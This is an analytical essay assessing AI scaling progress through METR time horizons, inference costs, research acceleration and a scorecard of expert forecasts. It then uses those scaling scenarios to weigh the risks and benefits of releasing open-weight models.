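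The trend is much more certain than the latest figure. Opus 4.6 came out 14 months after o1. If its time horizon is 12 hours, the length of task that models can complete doubled every 3.4 months over that period. If it is seven hours, the length doubled about every four months, and at the bottom of METR's interval, every 4.8 months. These estimates leave out the uncertainty about o1's horizon, but only a much larger error would turn the growth of 2025 into a plateau.

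The results are weaker evidence about future progress. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves that matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's tests have also become harder to run as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

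### The critics of the METR graph

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, objects that 50% success is too low a standard and that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. METR's data give some support to the second objection, since models sometimes fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Requiring a higher success rate mainly shifts the graph down. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, but that of Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, was about four hours.

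In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticised METR's tasks. Of the 170 in the original set, 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and only seven took at least eight hours. Nearly all the rest came from a collection called HCAST. About a third of HCAST's tasks had public solutions, which models might have seen in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A developer could gain those successes by training on similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning.

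METR's March analysis helps to test these objections. Only 15% of tasks in the enlarged set were public, and removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, so memorised solutions cannot explain the trend. Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of five long research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that kind of problem. Even so, the drop supports the critics' point that a few tasks can move the result.

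The human times are also unreliable. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length. If METR had overstated every task's length threefold, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grew with the length of the task, or with newer models, could create a false trend. METR thinks some error of this kind has occurred, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. Capping all tasks at eight hours reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

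A more serious objection is that test-based estimates may overstate the length of tasks that AI can handle in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that employees gave to AI. Naam estimates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests and the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long.

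Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who have general skills but do not know the project, while an expert may work up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect expert time, a gap of three or four times remains, which messy instructions and hard-to-check results could explain. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's tests. This is the best evidence that the graph exaggerates progress in practice, although it covers only a few months at one company, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves.

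### How much came from costlier inference

Ord believes that most of the recent gains came from using more computation for each answer. In the comparisons Ord relies on, reasoning training helped only modestly when answers stayed short, and most of the improvement came when the models wrote much more. Ord also notes that the hourly cost of running some AI agents is approaching that of hiring a person. If added computation per answer is the main source of progress, that progress cannot continue for long, because users will not pay ten times as much for each answer every year.

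Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* uses the cost of running models on METR's tasks to reach the opposite conclusion. A reader's comment on the post suggests testing this by comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If horizons double every four months, the tasks are eight times as long after a year, so an attempt can cost eight times as much without raising the price per hour of human work replaced. If the cost rose 30-fold, that price would almost quadruple, and people would eventually be cheaper.

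At $150 an hour, paying a person to do a 12-hour task costs $1,800. A model that succeeds half the time saves an average of $900 per attempt, before the cost of checking its work, so an attempt could cost hundreds of dollars and still be worth making. Total spending on inference can therefore rise steeply while AI remains worth using. Even if Ord is right about the source of the gains, he may be wrong about how soon they must end.

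The released models do not allow a clean separation between the effects of training and of writing more. o1 had the same base model loss as GPT-4o and did far better, but it differed in both respects. The two also depend on each other, since a model that has not learned to use a long chain of reasoning gains little from being allowed one. Epoch AI's WeirdML V2 index, the only measure on which progress did not accelerate, offers some support for Ord. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress may have been ordinary there because these limits kept models from using more computation to improve their answers. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

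Ord's explanation fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. Once base models began to improve again, developers could make progress without making answers longer.

### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than two months with internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI doing research probably caused most of the increase.

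According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. On those figures, Anthropic progressed twice as fast as before with AI, and would have progressed 1.2 times as fast without it.

Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

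Even the public data have other possible explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread of posts, points out that OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration in ECI scores, while Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. OpenAI's doubling coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so Anthropic's could reflect the same change a year later.

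In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. Mythos is a larger class of model than the earlier Opus models, so some of the apparent acceleration could be the ordinary benefit of scale. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

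The timing is also evidence against the view that AI caused the acceleration from the start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but less than 1% in February, when the acceleration had already begun. AI can help researchers without leading their work, for instance by writing code that they design, but large gains from AI-led research could only have come later in the year.

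METR's tests also show that public models have only recently begun to improve AI training. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1%. The newer models could therefore contribute to a heavily optimised project, but at that budget they still cost more than people for the same improvement.

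METR's central estimate may well be right for autumn 2026. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

### Mathematics in 2026

OpenAI had tested its models on open math problems for more than a year. It began getting groundbreaking results when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that this model, or one built on the same base, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with the main result checked in Lean.

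These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that gains from training had stopped mattering in practice. They also avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, because the answers could not have leaked into the training data. However, mathematics suits current methods unusually well, because software can check a formal proof and a model can discard any number of failed attempts.

OpenAI attributes the breakthrough to lower loss. Mowshowitz accepts that the two occurred together but questions whether lower loss caused the breakthrough, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. The same upgrade could have brought better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would separate the effects of the three.

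## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Outsiders can't check how much AI speeds up its own development, so the debate about what comes next relies heavily on expert judgement. Experts have warned since at least 2022 that scaling was near its end, and enough time has passed to compare many forecasts with results. People who thought larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains were partly right for about two years. Those who expected AI progress as a whole to stall were wrong, and most other forecasters also underestimated it.

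### Marcus and the wall

The best-known warning is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits and nearing diminishing returns. He described scaling laws as observations that might not hold forever, and objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He thought the best way forward was to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules.

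Marcus gave no date, and his "may" and "perhaps" make the forecast hard to score. As a claim about 2022, it was wrong. GPT-4, released a year later, had a much lower loss than GPT-3.5 and was far more capable. Part of Marcus's evidence came from DeepMind's work on Gopher, where scaling had helped less with reasoning and common sense. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed later that month that Gopher had been trained on too little text, which probably explains some of the weakness.

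Marcus's advice to combine neural networks with conventional software has held up better. In many of the mathematical results of 2026, a neural network found and wrote the proof, and conventional software checked it. But he had doubted that neural networks could reason well enough to find such proofs.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Nobody has refuted that claim. He repeated it in February 2025 in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), writing that "pure scaling has not worked". One of his examples was Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When he used the model, it generated a false report of an earthquake in Montana.

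In the same article, Marcus made forecasts that are easier to check. He doubted that inference scaling would be enough, because developers mainly demonstrated it in mathematics and programming, where they could produce large amounts of verified data. He also expected a major financial correction, "possibly soon". Reasoning models improved most in those two fields, but by much more than he expected. The correction had not come by late 2026, and Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in the first five months of that year. It is still unclear whether investors will get their money back.

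In February 2026, Marcus pointed out in *Promises are cheap* that AI could do only 2.5% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects. Nine months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3%. Marcus's view of hallucinations held up better. A public database listed 914 cases of lawyers caught relying on them, up from 112 less than a year earlier. Part of the rise is probably because more lawyers were using AI, but hallucinations were clearly still a problem.

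### Sutskever and the age of scaling

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carried more weight, because he co-founded OpenAI and had been a leading advocate of scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him calling the 2010s "the age of scaling" and the present an age of discovery. In a talk that December, he predicted pretraining as developers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 instead. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform AI.

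OpenAI's flat losses at the time support what Sutskever said about 2024. If research was a main cause of the steep fall in losses in 2026, as OpenAI believes, that fits his emphasis on new ideas, but not the stronger interpretation of his remarks, common at the time, that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as replying "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saw no evidence that progress was levelling off but said it "could stop at any time". Both were right about AI as a whole, but Sutskever described OpenAI's situation with pretraining alone better than Altman did.

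### What researchers thought in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of whom worked in universities. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result cannot show that scaling is near its limit, though journalists often cite it as evidence of that. The reported result includes no date, and it doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which some respondents may have counted as current approaches and others as new ones. It also doesn't cover how far scaling could go without reaching AGI, so someone who expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems and still fall short of AGI would have given the same answer as someone who expected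 progress to stop that summer.

Another survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A foundation offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* describes how an OpenAI model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours in September 2026. The median estimate was therefore about 28 years too late.

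### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. He had joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025, and he scored his own answers along with those of other groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

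| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
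| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, so the typical forecasts for the first two tests were even further off. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

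Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. A test score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if the same trend continues, a score of 10% should next go to 20%, not 12%. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will greatly underestimate progress while scores are low.

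Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly in Todd's view. By his rule of thumb, something they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within about six months. It didn't, but Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's own code in September, 18 months after the forecast. Most other companies are probably well behind, so even a year late, the forecast had probably come true only at Anthropic.

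*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has also done well. Todd cites an estimate from the group that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate at that time was about $65 billion.

### How the questions affect the score

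A different choice of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed were Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years.

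Five forecasts are too few to support a general conclusion, and bold predictions with short deadlines are the most likely to fail. The site also records only whether a prediction came true on time, so Amodei's forecast counts as a complete miss there, while Todd would call it about a year late.

Todd's selection favours the other side, because most of his questions concern mathematics, programming and AI companies' revenue, where progress has been fastest. Naam argues that benchmarks in general lean towards clear-cut tasks because test designers need to grade the answers automatically. The errors are also related. If forecasters all missed the faster trend after 2024, they would underestimate progress on nearly every question for the same reason, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence than it appears.

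Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, distinguishes more sharply between AI's progress and its effects. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but is puzzled by the lack of disruption to growth, jobs and daily life. A forecaster could have an excellent record on AI's progress but a poor one on its effects.

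### Forecasters and their interests

People who work at AI companies know things outsiders don't, such as how well unreleased models perform, but they profit if investors believe that progress will continue. Marcus would like newspapers that print executives' predictions to mention the executives' conflicts of interest and past records. This seems sensible, though readers who dismissed those predictions entirely would have done worse than readers who added a year to the predicted dates.

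Sceptics have interests too. When Sutskever said that pretraining had plateaued, his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money for chips than its rivals. Marcus says he has spent his career lobbying for hybrid systems. But interests don't reliably predict what people will say. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters today, is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

### What a good record implies about a future limit

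Results up to 2026 count heavily against the view that AI had already reached its limit, but they barely help to decide whether a limit will arrive in 2029. Two forecasters who both expect rapid progress until the end of 2028 would have identical scores today, even if one of them expects a plateau after that.

Forecasters can also be right about scaling but wrong about when it will lead to AGI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how fast computing power for AI was growing and made several guesses at how much AGI would need, some of them based on the human brain. From these she calculated that there would be enough computing power for AGI in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her assumptions mostly held up but that her date now looks about 20 years too late. Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022.

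Experts' dates have since moved both later and earlier. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts how hopes faded during 2025, when reasoning models got much better at mathematics and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates closer again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

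### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Experts now disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up AI research as suddenly as it sped up mathematics. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He accepts that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that AI researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

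Pachocki also expects new and transformative abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the fast rate METR measured in 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in about two to four months. At the earlier rate, it would take one and a half to two and a half years. Because Pachocki has not named any specific abilities, that part of his forecast will not be as easy to check as the date.

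Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is best at. Current models are persistent and can connect ideas from distant fields, but there is little evidence that they can ask deep new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a method works. He gives the transformer as an example of an idea that was within reach before anyone found it, citing the researcher Sholto Douglas's belief that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

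However, checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method at scale can occupy thousands of chips. The best public models made only small gains in METR's July experiment. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also concedes that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, and denies that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

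Erdil's doubts are about what happens after AI can do the research. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. For an explosion to happen, AI systems would have to keep finding better methods for many rounds with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely.

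When AI systems do all the AI research, whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose they take four months to double the efficiency of their methods, and the same chips can then do twice as much research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes three months and the third just over two, so progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes five months and the third more than six, so progress slows down.

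The economists Garicano and Imas think the second case is more likely. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a separate doubt. If intelligence consists mostly of many separate skills, AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming would still have to learn most other jobs one by one.

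Erdil's opponent in the debate was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. Their predictions for the coming year differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

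## How expectations about scaling change the argument over release

Developers have to decide whether to publish today's models before anyone knows which forecasts for 2027 are right. Their expectations about scaling affect how long they think a published model will stay among the best, and how soon they think open models could help someone cause serious harm. But people who agree about the pace of AI still disagree about release, because they differ on how fast society can build defences and on whether criminals or powerful companies worry them more.

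### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for estimating marginal risk. The method counts only the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. By this measure, a model that gives out biological information anyone can read on Wikipedia adds no marginal risk by doing so.

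Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work. Next the analyst looks for evidence of extra harm from open models, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

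They also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because people can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. For software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. But this second estimate depends on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Estimating marginal risk therefore depends partly on a forecast about scaling.

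It also depends on what one compares the new model with. Suppose R(c) is the risk to society when the best open model has capability c on some index, and each new open model is one point better than the last. After 14 releases, the marginal risks add up to

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(14) − R(13)] = R(14) − R(0)

Each release may add only a little risk compared with the model before it, but these additions sum to the whole difference in risk between the original model and the last one. This hardly matters if progress stops after one release. If progress continues, developers who compare each model only with its predecessor could approve 14 small increases that add up to a level of risk they would have rejected in a single release.

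Kapoor and colleagues say that their method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### The value of waiting

Because a company cannot take back a published model, waiting is valuable if it will learn something important in the meantime.

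Take an invented example. A model would bring 10 units of benefit in its first year as an open model. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings another 100 units later, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and does 200 units of damage later. The expected value of publishing it now is

10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80

If the developer spends the year on tests that show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Waiting gives up 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 20, so it is better than publishing now, even though publishing now looks worthwhile.

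The advantage of waiting disappears if the tests would catch only half of the dangerous cases. Waiting also achieves less if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because most of the damage would happen anyway.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends that developers keep some models closed "at least initially" and consider publishing them once safety methods and society's defences have improved. It also warns against relying on the good record of open-source software, where many outside programmers find and fix bugs. A flaw in a large model takes much more time and money to investigate than a software bug, and often has no simple fix.

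### If progress stops

A lasting plateau would limit the risk from publishing a model. No stronger open model would follow, so society could spend years learning how people misuse the existing ones and improving its defences. The public would also benefit for longer, because the published model would not become obsolete.

Keeping the model closed would also achieve less over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model of the performance a training budget can buy. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more groups can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models, which the paper calls the performance effect. Normally the leaders stay ahead while others reach the performance the leaders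 had earlier. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and the others catch up.

The access effect can be fast. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in five years.

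How long this takes depends on the kind of plateau. If algorithms also stopped improving, only cheaper chips would lower the cost. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and at that pace the same thousandfold drop in cost would take 20 years. A developer could then keep a closed model out of most people's hands for much longer.

The case against release is strongest if models have already passed a dangerous level when progress stops, because defenders would then have no better model to protect them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies may use their more advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones, though governments may have to hire the companies to do it. This advantage shrinks as models approach a scaling limit. The companies could still run many more copies than an attacker,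 which might be enough to search software for flaws. It might not be enough in biology, where even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

A plateau is therefore a good reason to publish only if models stop improving before they become dangerous. Developers would also need a safety margin, because people can keep improving a published model with new tools and further training after the best closed models have stopped improving.

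### If progress comes from inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that published weights matter less if developers improve their systems mainly by letting them reason for longer. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the gains from pretraining free, because the developer has already paid for them, but has to pay for the extra computation that longer reasoning requires every time they ask a question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called this "bring your own compute".

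The earlier Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of scaling:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Using 100 times as much inference adds two orders of magnitude, which count as 1.4, and 10^1.4 is about 25. The model then performs roughly as if its developer had used 25 times the pretraining compute. Ord bases the rule on research suggesting that ten times the inference is worth between three and ten times the pretraining, so the uncertainty grows quickly:

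| Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in pretraining by the rule | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 3 to 10 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 630 times | 100 to 10,000 times |

Many models may be unable to reach the last row. Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that developers need substantial research to go further.

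Inference is an expensive way to get better answers if one needs many of them. Under Chinchilla's balance, a developer that uses ten times the pretraining compute makes the model about three times as large, so each answer costs about three times as much. By Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from inference alone takes 27 times as many tokens per answer, so each answer costs almost nine times as much as one from the larger model. That would make the open weights much less attractive to a company that serves millions of customers or a criminal who wants to run millions of scams.

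Someone who needs only a few good answers would need little computation to run a released model. Forethought's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens, which imply about 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining. If an attacker asks 1,000 questions and lets the model write 100,000 tokens on each, that takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. This is 1/300,000 of the computation used in pretraining, so free weights save the attacker almost all of the computation.

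Ord accepts this exception. He warns that inference scaling could make some misuse easier, such as finding the information needed for a biological weapon, because more models could reach the necessary level. He also told 80,000 Hours that people might greatly improve models whose weights are already public by running them for longer, though he added that anyone with that much compute could have trained their own model. The calculation suggests that this last point applies only to large-scale misuse.

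High running costs are also temporary. If the price of computation halved every two years, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in about 13 years. If better algorithms also helped and running costs fell fourfold a year, as training costs have, it would disappear in a little over three years. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that costs might fall almost tenfold each year, which would cut this to a little over two years. Ord expects costs to stop falling eventually, but does not know at what level.

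Distillation could remove the cost sooner. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. After 40 days, it had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Much of the skill that had first required search was now in the weights, although the program was still much stronger with search.

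Ord doubted in October 2025 that this would work as well for language models, because developers had not yet done it successfully. But even partial success would put some of the gains from longer reasoning into published weights. OpenAI's pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, and anyone with those models' weights would have that improvement without paying for longer answers.

Inference scaling reduces the benefits of open weights more than it reduces the worst risks, because most benefits come from ordinary people and businesses using a model many times, while a terrorist group may need only a few answers. The argument for release is that high running costs would slow large-scale abuse and leave time to respond, while researchers could still study the model. This argument is stronger if the main worry is large-scale abuse than if it is misuse that takes only a few answers.

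### If training gains continue

If base models keep improving, a model published today will soon fall behind. The leading companies will have better models to use for defence, and many other developers will soon be able to train an equivalent. For example, if the cost of matching a model falls fourfold a year, it halves every six months. Keeping the model closed would therefore deny people its benefits for a small and temporary reduction in risk.

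This argument works for one model at a time. A developer could repeat it every year until its open models reached a dangerous level, and by then it might be hard to stop. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that early openness can become a norm or a commitment that developers find hard to abandon.

Bostrom is mainly concerned that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer. Suppose a developer needs six months to add and test safety controls after the rest of its system works. It can stop to do this if it is a year ahead of its rivals, but with a three-month lead it may be overtaken by someone less careful. A small lead also makes it harder to use a safety method that slows the system down. Having more competitors near the front raises the chance that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

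Bostrom was writing mainly about sharing research and source code. Publishing weights reveals less about how a developer trained its model, so it probably helps rivals less, although they can still study the model and build on it. Openness can also make AI safer. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety, so outside researchers may be especially useful for finding safety problems.

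Bostrom thinks the best policy may depend on how far away advanced AI is. If it is distant, rivals will learn today's methods long before the dangerous stage, so sharing them now has little downside. A developer who agrees with Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation has less reason to worry about sharing than one who agrees with Daniel Kokotajlo that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. A project could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not be a reliable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

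### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. A government can monitor the few companies able to train the most advanced models. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and Toner estimates that one that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to restrict it forever would have to monitor a growing number of people, and its efforts would become less effective over time.

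Toner prefers to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when an advanced model first has a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. During this time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies strengthen their computer security. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer.

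A hypothetical example shows why the speed of progress matters so much. Suppose open models become dangerous at 14 index points above today's best open model, and defences will take 18 months to build, starting today.

| Progress of open models | Open models reach the dangerous level | Time without adequate defences |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | After 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 points a year | After 24 months | None |
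| 0 points a year | Never | None |

Only the fastest progress leaves a gap. That gap would close if every developer delayed its open releases by six months, but a delay by one developer would do little if others published equally capable models. These results hold only if today's open models are still below the dangerous level. If they were already past it, society would be exposed for 18 months at all three speeds, or permanently if no defence worked.

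Governments may not start work on defences until someone demonstrates the danger. Suppose work starts when a closed model reaches the dangerous level, and the best closed model is seven points ahead of the best open one. If models improve by 14 points a year, defenders get six months' notice, and the gap before defences are ready grows to 12 months. At seven points a year, they get 12 months' notice, and a six-month gap appears where there was none before. This is why Toner also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would let defenders start earlier.

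Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also argue for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They point out that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers build advanced models, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

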